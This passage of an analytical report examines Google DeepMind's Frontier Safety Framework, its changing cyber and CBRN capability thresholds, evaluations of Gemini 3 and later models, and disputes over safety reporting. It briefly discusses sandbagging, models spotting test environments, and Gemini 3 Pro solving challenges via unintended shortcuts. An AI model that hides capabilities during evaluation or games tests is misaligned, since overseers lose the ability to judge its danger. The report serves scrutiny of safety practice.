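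Google DeepMind also does not specify whether "severe" refers to the harm from a successful attack or to the expected harm a model adds. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and one person attempts it each decade. The model then adds 90 expected deaths per decade. An attack that kills 10,000 people is surely severe, but 90 expected deaths over ten years might not be. Google DeepMind does not give a figure for either quantity.

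In its November report on the model, Google DeepMind says it based its harm estimates on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the estimates highly uncertain, because there is little historical data, and uses them to prioritise scenarios. This is reasonable, but it means a threshold based on expected harm is no easier to measure than the one it replaced. For cyber uplift it may be harder, because evaluators have to estimate both the cost savings and what attackers would do with them.

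Google DeepMind probably intended only more dangerous models to reach the new levels. Flynn and colleagues write that the company "sharpened" the definitions to identify the critical threats that need its most rigorous governance. Version 3 also omits version 2's caveat about how far the CCLs would translate into real-world harm.

### Eleven of twelve and none of thirteen

For the cyber assessment, Google DeepMind focused on the 12 hard challenges in the original key skills benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 using unintended shortcuts. Experts who read the transcripts judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, since the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Counting both is the cautious choice, and excluding them leaves 9.

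This put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. Google had earlier said its models were below the CCL because they struggled with the hard challenges, and that explanation no longer applied. Google DeepMind says it had expected the original challenges to become inadequate soon and had worked with the same outside company on 13 harder ones.

The original hard challenges each test a single bottleneck task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the new ones each simulate a whole attack. The model may have to scout a network, exploit a weakness to get in, map the machines inside and then break into another one. Unlike the original set, the new challenges also cover all seven types of attack in Google's study of attack costs.

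Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the 13 from end to end. Google DeepMind said these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the CCL.

External testers also gave the model tasks from realistic operations and found that it did worse on the hard ones. It was faster than people at some tasks, including well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team considered these findings consistent with the internal results.

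### What a score of zero leaves open

A model that completes three stages of a four-stage attack but always fails the last one scores zero, the same as a model that can't complete any. But the first model is much more useful to an attacker. If each stage requires $250,000 of expert labour, it cuts the cost of the attack from $1 million to $250,000, because the attacker has to pay people only for the last stage.

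Google DeepMind accepts that partial help matters, but for the new challenges it published only the end-to-end result, not how far the model got in each. This is slightly odd, because the company had just removed the CCL for autonomous attacks, yet it relied on a test of autonomous attacks to rule out uplift.

If Gemini 3 Pro had a 50% chance of completing each of an attack's four stages, it would succeed in about 6% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 75. Google DeepMind lists 75 attempts per challenge for the model but does not specify whether this applies to the new set. If it does, the score of zero was not simply bad luck, and each attack probably contained at least one obstacle that the model could hardly ever get past. The uplift depends on whether a skilled person could get past that obstacle in five minutes or would need three weeks.

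Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools and a higher step limit than the older models, whose attempts ended after 40 steps. It was the only model that could search the web during the challenges. It also had a tool for reading long files on Linux systems and could run Python on Windows. However, Google DeepMind lists fewer attempts for Gemini 3 Pro (75) than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (100).

Some of the rise from 6 to 11 may therefore come from the tools and the longer attempts, so the increase probably overstates how much the model itself improved. On the new challenges, the better tools and extra steps strengthen Google DeepMind's case, because a model that still fails with them is more likely to lack the ability. Google DeepMind says it prefers to measure its newest models accurately, even if this makes them harder to compare with older ones. That is the right priority for a safety test, since attackers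 will also give a model whatever tools they can.

A model could also score zero on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested and hides its ability, which developers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and found none. It reports searching transcripts by hand only in the tests of machine learning research and misalignment, where Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified its environment as artificial. There is no particular reason to suspect sandbagging in the cyber tests, but a manual search would be most useful for a set of complete failures.

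Google DeepMind did not state what score on the new challenges would have put the model at the CCL, which is the largest gap in its reporting. Gemini 3 Pro could have been quite close if completing one of the 13 would be enough, but well below the threshold if it would take ten. The company hoped to report more details in future, but its February 2026 model card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives no score on the new set either. It reports only that cyber capabilities had increased and that the model was still below the CCL.

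The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is plausible, but "confirm" is too strong. The 13 failures are good evidence that the model could not carry out a high-impact attack alone. They are much weaker evidence about how far it would reduce costs for a skilled team that used it for the tasks it could do and did the rest itself.

### Why there was no CBRN alert

Google DeepMind's CBRN verdict changed more. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August, and three months later Gemini 3 Pro did not.

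The multiple-choice results do not explain this. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, including a notable gain over Deep Think on DNA-cloning questions. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test showed no statistically significant change.

In the open-ended tests, which now included some multi-turn questions, specialists found the answers generally accurate. But the answers added little to what was already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that someone with low or medium resources would need to act on them. The uplift the specialists did find was mostly saved time.

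The red-teamers reached a similar conclusion, judging that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal uplift over the internet alone in all four domains. They worked through detailed scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help at each stage with a short summary of what a person could find online without it. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, its main benefit was gathering public information faster. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable, but again contained little new information.

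The external testers' findings were a little less reassuring. The chemical and biological testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but gave people with less training minimal and sometimes negative value. The radiological and nuclear testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, but found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. Google DeepMind also considered early results from the laboratory trial with novices, which had used older models.

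These findings support the view that Gemini 3 Pro would not have enabled an untrained person to make a weapon. They are less conclusive for the medium-resourced actors that Google DeepMind had just added to the definition, because such actors might well include, or be able to hire, the technically trained people for whom the model did save time.

Saving time can also increase risk. Someone who would give up after a year could finish a project if a model shortened it from two years to ten months. In the formula above, this would raise the chance of success and might also raise the number of attempts. Google DeepMind decided that the time savings were too small to lead to severe additional harm, but it did not publish how it estimated harm from time saved.

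### Model, evidence or definition

The alert could have disappeared because Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think, because Google DeepMind had better evidence, or because the new definition set a different standard.

Gemini 3 Pro was probably not less capable than Deep Think in general. It matched or beat Deep Think on the biology benchmarks for which Google DeepMind describes the changes. It scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, according to Google DeepMind, while Deep Think had scored 34.8%. General capabilities matter here because Google had named them as one of the two main reasons for the CBRN alert. There may still be some real difference, since Deep Think uses more computation on each answer and the specialists mainly faulted Gemini 3 Pro for a lack of detail.

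The evidence had probably improved by November. Red-teamers had earlier seen substantial uplift from Deep Think at some stages, but now they had a written baseline for every stage. With a baseline, experts have less need to guess what an attacker could find online, and they may learn that more is available than they had assumed. This could lower their uplift estimates even if the model and the definition stayed the same. Google DeepMind had also decided by then that Deep Think was below the CCL after all, so it had reason to think its first reading had been too cautious.

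Google DeepMind emphasized the definition in its own explanation, writing that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It did not claim that the model would have stayed below the old threshold. Including medium-resourced actors should have made an alert more likely, so if the new definition prevented one, the new requirement of severe expected harm must have outweighed that change.

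The new definition and the better baseline probably account for most of the change, though the published results don't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, Google DeepMind would have to test Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro with the same method and judge both by the same definition.

In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects to the reasoning behind the new verdict. He thinks Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing and rarely write down. In his view, this may work for now, but Google has no good plan for noticing when a model starts to supply that knowledge, and is assuming that the change will be gradual and will show up in its tests.

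Google DeepMind says it is investing in laboratory trials, but for Gemini 3 Pro it had only experts' judgement of the model's written answers. Such answers are a poor guide to whether a novice could follow them at a laboratory bench.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Watchorn and Frederiksen, two board members of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that Gemini 3 Pro "may have reached" the version 2 cyber CCL. They write that Google classified the model as below the CCL only after changing both the definition and the benchmark, and that the model itself had not become safer.

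They argue, without accusing Google of bad faith, that outsiders cannot tell a real improvement in safety from a reclassification when a company controls the thresholds, definitions and tests. They compare this with self-regulation in industries such as tobacco and gambling, and argue that a company may find it easier to revise its framework than to delay an important product.

Google DeepMind has published only one verdict for each model on each risk at launch, and each time it used whichever definition was then in force:

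| Model and risk | Under version 2 | Under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, cyber | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | No published verdict |
| Deep Think, CBRN | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out at launch | No verdict clearly under this version |
| Gemini 3 Pro, cyber | No published verdict | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, CBRN | No published verdict | Alert threshold and CCL not reached |

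The charge concerns the third row, where the version 2 verdict is missing. A crude calculation shows why the suspicion is reasonable. If each of the 12 hard challenges represented an equal share of an attack's cost, and the model did the 11 it solved for free, the cost would fall twelvefold, passing the old threshold. Excluding the two challenges it solved through shortcuts, the cost would fall fourfold, short of the threshold.

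But an attacker also has to join such tasks together, and the results on the new challenges suggest that Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with this. If joining them makes up a fifth of an attack's cost and the model can't help with it, the total cost falls less than fourfold even with 11 challenges solved. The savings that 2024 tools already offered would reduce that figure further. A high score on the old challenges therefore doesn't settle whether the model reached the old threshold, and Watchorn and Frederiksen do not show that it did. They also leave out the change of baseline, which made the new cyber level easier to reach.

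Google DeepMind had fairly strong reasons for the changes. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than the cost of an attack. The old challenges were also close to saturation, since a benchmark on which a model scores 11 out of 12 can hardly measure its successor's improvement. These reasons justify a harder benchmark, but they don't justify changing the definition at the same time without reporting a result under the old one.

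The company also kept its mitigations for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, which makes it harder to argue that it changed the definitions to release the model with fewer protections. Security would not have changed much either, because Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection for the weights at these CCLs in both versions.

The main practical difference is that Google DeepMind would have needed a safety case for its cyber safeguards if Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber CCL. Google DeepMind reports that it reviewed and approved the launch through its internal processes, but does not mention a safety case.

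### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro reduced the cost of high-impact attacks compared with the AI tools of 2024. If the reduction were tenfold or more, the new definition would have reclassified a model that was over the old threshold. If it were threefold, the model would have been below both thresholds and the accusation would be wrong. Google DeepMind may already have most of what it needs for this estimate, because it says its cyber tests still aim to show the average cost reduction for attackers, even though the CCL no longer depends on that number.

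Stage-by-stage results on the 13 new challenges would help with the estimate. If the model usually failed at the first break-in, it would have saved an attacker little, but its score of zero would be much less reassuring if it usually reached the last step. A controlled trial with skilled security professionals would help even more.

For the CBRN level, Google DeepMind could apply the version 3 definition to its existing records on Deep Think. If Deep Think would not have triggered an alert under that definition, the new definition explains why Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger one. If it would have, the cause must be Gemini 3 Pro itself or how the experts tested it.

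Outsiders could not tell from any of this why Google DeepMind changed the definitions when it did. They would need to know whether the company drafted them before or after it first saw Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results. It tested several versions of the model during development but has not published the dates. The company could not have fitted the new definition to the results if it had not yet seen them. The timing would look worse if it had, though the new definition could still be better than the old one.

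## Tracked levels, adjustable alerts and the Gemini models of 2026

Google DeepMind updated the Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, about seven months after version 3. It did not change the wording of either uplift CCL, but two other changes affect what an alert means. Google DeepMind added a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL), for CBRN weapons but not for cyberattacks. It also allowed itself to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it.

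### A tier for lesser harm

A model reaches a TCL when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind has set two TCLs. One covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of CBRN attacks on that scale. The other covers models that understand their situation and get around basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

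The CBRN TCL covers some models that version 3 might have missed. For example, a model might make it much easier to release a poison that would kill about twenty people, but give no help with anything larger. Under version 3, that model might have reached no level, because the CCL requires additional expected harm at a severe scale. Now it could reach the TCL, and Google would have to add safeguards and review the remaining risk before releasing it.

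TCLs and alert thresholds are easy to confuse, because both are below the CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains the difference. An alert threshold is a warning that a model may be approaching a CCL, while a TCL is a level of dangerous ability in its own right. They also lead to different obligations:

| | Alert threshold | CBRN TCL | CBRN CCL |
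|---|---|---|---|
| What it indicates | The model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment | Risk of significant harm without safeguards | Risk of severe harm without safeguards |
| What Google must do | Assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan | Add safeguards and assess the remaining risk | The same, plus a safety case |
| Internal review before external release | Not specified | Required | Required |
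| Protection of the weights | Not specified | Whatever Google judges adequate | Security level 2+ recommended |

The TCL would have been useful in August 2025, when Google could not tell whether Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL. Google added safeguards and reviewed them before launch, although its rules did not clearly require this. Under version 3.1, such a model would probably be past the TCL, since a model that might help with a severe attack can presumably help with a lesser one. Google would then have to add the safeguards and review them, and only the safety case and the stricter security would depend on whether the model had reached the CCL.

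Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. It tests how close a model is to a TCL but has not committed to a warning level below the TCL, so it may not learn that safeguards are necessary until it tests the model it is about to release.

The lack of a cyber TCL is harder to justify. Google DeepMind says it may add TCLs for more risks as its threat modelling develops. An obvious candidate is Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which was in version 2 but dropped from version 3. It covered models that make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper. Thousands of such attacks could do significant harm even if none was severe. For now, the only formal warning below the cyber CCL is the alert that Gemini models first triggered in 2025.

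Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for models at the CBRN and cyber CCLs from level 2 to "level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. This partly addresses the risk that one group steals a model's weights and a less capable group uses them. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation make costlier security unnecessary.

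### Where significant harm becomes severe

The GovAI reviewer considers TCLs good practice and thinks other companies should adopt something similar, but objects that Google DeepMind does not explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm in practice, even though this distinction separates the two levels.

The objection is serious. Suppose a model greatly increases the likelihood of an attack that would kill 500 people. If severe harm starts at 10,000 deaths, the model belongs at the TCL and Google doesn't need a safety case. If it starts at 100, the model may be at the CCL. The lower limit is just as unclear, so a reader who learns that a model is below the TCL doesn't know whether Google is worried about attacks that could kill five people or only about much larger ones.

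The reviewer does not discuss another difference between the two definitions. The CCL depends on additional expected harm, which combines the size of an attack with its likelihood, while the TCL depends on a "material risk" that attacks will happen. Google DeepMind does not say how likely an attack must be for the risk to count as material.

Some vagueness may be unavoidable, because casualties from a hypothetical attack are hard to predict. Google DeepMind could still publish a rough range for each term without revealing which routes to an attack it worries about. In its September 2026 model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, it applies the TCLs without explaining the difference.

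### Updating an alert threshold

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's response plan after an alert "may include updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate", but only if the risk from the model remains acceptable and its capabilities remain "distant" from the CCL.

Google DeepMind could already adjust its thresholds if models were improving too fast for the buffer, which would normally mean lowering them. The new clause seems to be for raising them. Lowering a threshold that a model has already passed doesn't change that model's status, but raising it can turn the alert off.

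There is a reasonable case for this. On the earlier invented scale, the CCL is 100, the alert threshold is 70 and models gain up to 30 points between tests. If three successive models score 75, 78 and 81, all three trigger the alert. The second and third alerts add little, because Google already knows its models are above 70. If the threshold were 85, the next alert would show that a model had reached a new level.

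But the buffer would then be only 15 points. A model at 84 would not trigger an alert, and a gain of 30 would put its successor at 114, past the CCL. To justify the higher threshold, Google would need a reason to think 15 points were enough, such as testing twice as often, or new evidence that the CCL is really at 115 on this scale, which would restore the 30-point buffer.

If Google has placed the threshold correctly, a model above it could reach the CCL with one round of ordinary progress, so it is not meaningfully "distant". The clause makes most sense as a way to correct a threshold that was set too low. Repeated alerts alone do not show that it was.

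The cyber tests illustrate how an update might work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original key skills benchmark, so if the alert depends on those challenges, almost every stronger successor will trigger it. Google DeepMind could reasonably base a new threshold on the 13 harder challenges, perhaps at two completed attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none, so it would no longer be above the threshold, even though its capabilities would not have changed.

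After such a change, readers could easily mistake "alert threshold not reached" for evidence that a new model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind could prevent this by keeping the old threshold and adding a second, higher one, or by reporting results against both the old and new thresholds. It has not committed to announcing updates, and the framework does not name a body that must approve them.

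Version 3.1 is also unclear about what Google must do when a later model reaches the same alert threshold. Under the main text, Google must assess the model and prepare a plan whenever a model reaches an alert threshold. Under the glossary, response plans follow when "a new alert threshold has been reached". If "new" means that no earlier model had reached the threshold, Google could rely on an old plan for every later model that triggers the same alert. An updated threshold would presumably count as new, so raising a threshold could at least require Google to prepare another plan when a model reaches it.

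### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the repeated cyber alert

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, two months before version 3.1 of the framework, so the older rules applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro. The model again reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google DeepMind had done extra cyber testing because earlier models had passed the threshold.

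An update could turn off repeated alerts like this one. Turning it off then would have been poorly timed, because a more capable model has less of the buffer left before it reaches the same CCL. Google DeepMind did not publish the size of the capability increase, so readers cannot tell how much the buffer shrank.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but the description of 3.1 Pro is more worrying. Google DeepMind found that it could give "highly accurate and actionable information", but that its instructions for critical stages were still not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help the actors described in the CCL. In November, specialists had found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers consistently lacked the detail such people would need to act on them.

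Gemini 3 Pro might have avoided a repeat of the August 2025 alert partly because it used less computation on each answer than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had. That explanation doesn't work for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google DeepMind ran these CBRN tests with the model's own Deep Think mode on. The two Deep Think modes may differ in their details, but the lack of an alert for 3.1 Pro makes it more likely that the alert did not recur mainly because of the new definition and the better comparison with what people can find online.

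Google DeepMind continued to use mitigations for both risks.

### Helen King's statement

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that Google had not reached a critical capability level, citing evaluations it runs throughout development. She said that if the company found it was reaching one and "didn't have the appropriate mitigations, then we would not be launching". Her comments appeared in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, a story about a new Google DeepMind programme to help governments and researchers prevent and respond to biological threats.

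King promised to withhold models that reach a CCL only if they lack appropriate mitigations. This matches the framework, which allows Google to release a model at a CCL after an internal body approves its safety case. The release of Deep Think was also consistent with her promise, because Google had added safeguards when it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

The strength of her assurance depends on what Google considers appropriate, and Google may lower that standard if other companies release equally capable models with weaker safeguards. King's statement about past models is easier to interpret, but it came before Gemini 4 and does not cover it.

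The biological programme also gives trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners more access to Google's models. Axios reports that this counts as a "low-risk" restricted release under Google's framework. Version 3.1 allows Google DeepMind to skip its full capability assessment for such a release if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Skipping it is sensible for a small number of vetted users, as long as Google assesses the model fully before giving it to everyone else.

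### Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 and found that it did not reach any TCL or CCL. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page lists that model's card under 13 August 2026 and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card under 2 September, only 20 days later.

Google DeepMind relied on the August result for the newer model, 3.8 Flash. The company's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that assessments showed no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas the framework covers. Google DeepMind was therefore confident that the model was also "unlikely" to reach any TCL or CCL.

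This argument is weaker than the one for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, when Google DeepMind used tests of a more capable model to infer that a less capable one was safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on 3.7 Flash and is better at software engineering and other work. Better software engineering could also make a model better at hacking, so the argument depends on the finding that any gain in hacking ability was too small to matter. Google DeepMind did not publish the figures behind that finding.

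The rule does prevent small gains from accumulating unnoticed, because Google DeepMind has to compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, even if that isn't the most recent one. Suppose a gain of 10 points counts as material and each version improves by 4. If Google compared each version only with the one before, it would never need to repeat the full tests. Compared with the last fully tested version, the third update is 12 points better and triggers a new assessment. Gemini 3.8 Flash was only one step from a fully tested model, so small gains had little chance to accumulate.

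The September card is less informative about cyber alerts. It reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no TCL or CCL, but there is no cyber TCL, so for cyberattacks this means only that the model was below the CCL. The card does not mention alert thresholds, so 3.7 Flash could have triggered the same cyber alert as 3.1 Pro, stayed below it because Flash models are lighter, or faced an updated threshold.

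### Gemini 4

Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to cybersecurity defenders first (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 30 September 2026). It gave developers, businesses, scientists and consumers access on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

A staged release makes sense for a model with strong hacking skills, because it gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. The staged release isn't evidence that Argon reached the cyber CCL, since Google could take the same precaution with a model well below that level. General release doesn't show that Argon was below the CCL either, because Google may release a model at the CCL with an approved safety case.

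Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Google assessed the model against both the CCL and the new TCL for CBRN weapons, devoting about five pages to the CCL and one to the TCL. It assessed only the CCL for cyberattacks, which have no TCL. Independent testers examined both areas. The section headings include two findings on AI research, that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. They do not include the cyber or CBRN results.

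The report also has sections on how well Google's safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse and resist jailbreaks. Google had published no figures on either for Deep Think's CBRN safeguards. Another section is about whether the model recognised the CBRN tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case a low score would not be reassuring.

Google announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) calls it the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" and the ability to work on long tasks. It became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). On 23 November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included Argon but not Carbon, though Google may have published its assessment of Carbon elsewhere.

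Whether Carbon needed its own full assessment depends on how Google classifies it. Under version 3.1, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon shares Argon's training run, Google had to repeat the full assessment only if Carbon's abilities had grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. If Carbon came from a different run, it is a new frontier model and needed a full assessment before its first general release. In either case, Google's emphasis on cybersecurity is a good reason to retest Carbon in that area, where earlier Gemini models had the least buffer left.

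Google's cyber assessments are hard to compare with OpenAI's ratings of its own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical", while Google has a single cyber CCL with a different definition.

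## What outside reviewers could check and what they concluded

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. The first model card, published on 16 April, did not include the Frontier Safety Framework test results. For weeks, people outside the company used the model with no way of knowing it had reached the cyber alert threshold.

The alert probably became public on 28 April, 34 days after the release. TIME reports that Google then replaced the card with a 17-page version, which included specific test results and described improvements in areas such as hacking as "significant" though not yet dangerous. The 9 May edition of the card also suggests that Google had disclosed the alert earlier. Google says in that edition that it has renamed the March version of the model, but the paragraph announcing the alert still uses the old name, and the findings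 for the newer version follow as a separate update. Google seems to have written that paragraph for the previous edition.

It is less clear when Google learned of the alert. In the April card, it listed the framework's tests among the activities it had held "prior to release", but in the May card it described its testing without those words. This may be only an editorial change, and "release" could mean the preview of 16 April rather than the experimental version of 25 March. An outsider can't tell whether Google had finished the cyber tests before the public got the model. An alert does not oblige Google to hold a model back, so the March release was within its rules. But if Google finishes tests after a release, it can't prevent that release when the results are worse than expected.

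### The promises behind the dispute

The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accused Google of breaking promises to the US government. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identifies those promises.

In July 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than existing ones. The reports would cover the results of adversarial testing and the companies' safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. Google accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October.

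Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to be open about how they assess risks and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share the more detailed information with their home governments.

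On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". Google planned to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish the card at the production launch. But TIME points out that Google had just given the model to all free Gemini users, and with hundreds of millions of them, it is hard to call the release limited.

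After the first card appeared, a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety testing, but acknowledged that it might just have a policy of publishing results later.

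Google has a better case on the wording of its commitments than its critics allow. As Nolan and Kahn describe them, the White House and Seoul commitments include no deadline, so a report that arrives five weeks late still counts. The delay was also not unusual. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same interval as between Gemini 2.5 Pro's release and its first model card. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 more than a month after releasing it.

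The critics are right about the purpose of the commitments. People mainly need to know about a model's dangerous capabilities when it becomes available, and a company that can publish at any later date has promised very little.

### The letter from British parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over the Seoul commitments. Press reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed it, and its web page now lists 63. They include members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne.

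The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and to state for each model which government agencies and independent groups tested it and when.

PauseAI makes two charges in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter. It says Google violated the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, because Google's first report came almost a month late and did not mention external testing. It also says Google "explicitly" violated the commitment to explain the role of outsiders, because the company would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model.

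The second charge is more convincing. Google added a mention of "third-party external testers" to the card on 28 April but didn't identify them. It named some only in August, when a spokesperson told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that Google had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute got the model only after its public release, so it could not have warned the British government before the public had access. The delay doesn't clearly break the first commitment, because companies agreed to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate".

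*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and stood by its testing and reporting. The letter was somewhat out of date. The signatories complained of a minimal model card without substantive detail about external evaluations, but by then Google had described those evaluations at some length in the technical report *Gemini 2.5*, though without naming the testers.

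Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework 24 days after the letter. The new version partly meets the request about deployment by extending safety case reviews to previews, but this concerns internal approval rather than publication. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the change.

### Publication at launch

Google handled Deep Think differently. The model card is dated 1 August 2025, the day of the release, and includes both alerts and Google's admission that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. Outsiders could therefore read the least reassuring verdict Google had yet published on the day subscribers got the model, four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter. The Gemini 3 Pro card also came out on launch day, 18 November.

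Google's reporting lapsed in February 2026, when it released an upgraded Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 without any safety results. Google said the upgrade did not trigger a new assessment under the framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published the same month, includes results for the Deep Think mode.

This episode shows that publication at launch depends on what Google counts as a new model. Noam Brown of OpenAI defended Google at the time. He argued that developers should test each model with a large computing budget from the start, so that a mode that only runs the model for longer doesn't reveal unexpected capabilities. That would be a better system, but it works only if the earlier tests used as much computation as the later mode.

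### Strong scores without an explanation

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. He also argued that even prompt publication doesn't help much if readers can't tell what the results mean.

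For CBRN weapons, Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests (counting the parts of each benchmark separately) but did not compare them with human scores. A reader can't tell whether the company believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. Human scores would be enough to test the first claim, but the second needs a further argument, such as evidence that attackers also lack hands-on skills that a model can't teach in writing.

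Google argued that the model did not consistently get a user through the bottleneck stages. Stein-Perlman quotes this argument but gives it little weight. He is right that readers can't check it, because Google summarised its specialists' findings but published neither their grades nor a sample answer.

He is less critical of the cyber tests. He writes that the models' scores were low enough to suggest that they lacked dangerous capabilities, and objects mainly that Google did not state its thresholds or what would change its mind. This is reasonable, because a reader can be fairly confident that a model that fails most of the relevant tasks is not dangerous, even without knowing the exact threshold. If the model passes most of them, the reader needs to know what else it would have to do to reach the threshold. By November, when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 original hard challenges, the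 criticism of the CBRN results applied equally to the cyber results.

Stein-Perlman also believes that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly, for example by withholding useful tools or allowing only one attempt. Google DeepMind first reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.15 on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. That scoring change alone would have moved the model from well below to well above a hypothetical alert threshold of 0.5.

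The cyber alert is less exposed to this problem, since Google gave each model dozens of attempts and counted one success as enough. Stein-Perlman's starkest example of poor testing comes from Meta. When other researchers repeated some of its cyber tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta's model was still not dangerous, so the company had reached the right conclusion from bad evidence. Google's CBRN verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro may well be correct too, even though the published results did not establish it.

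### The comparison with the STREAM standard

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti checked more systematically what companies had disclosed. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compares Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4, chosen because they were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

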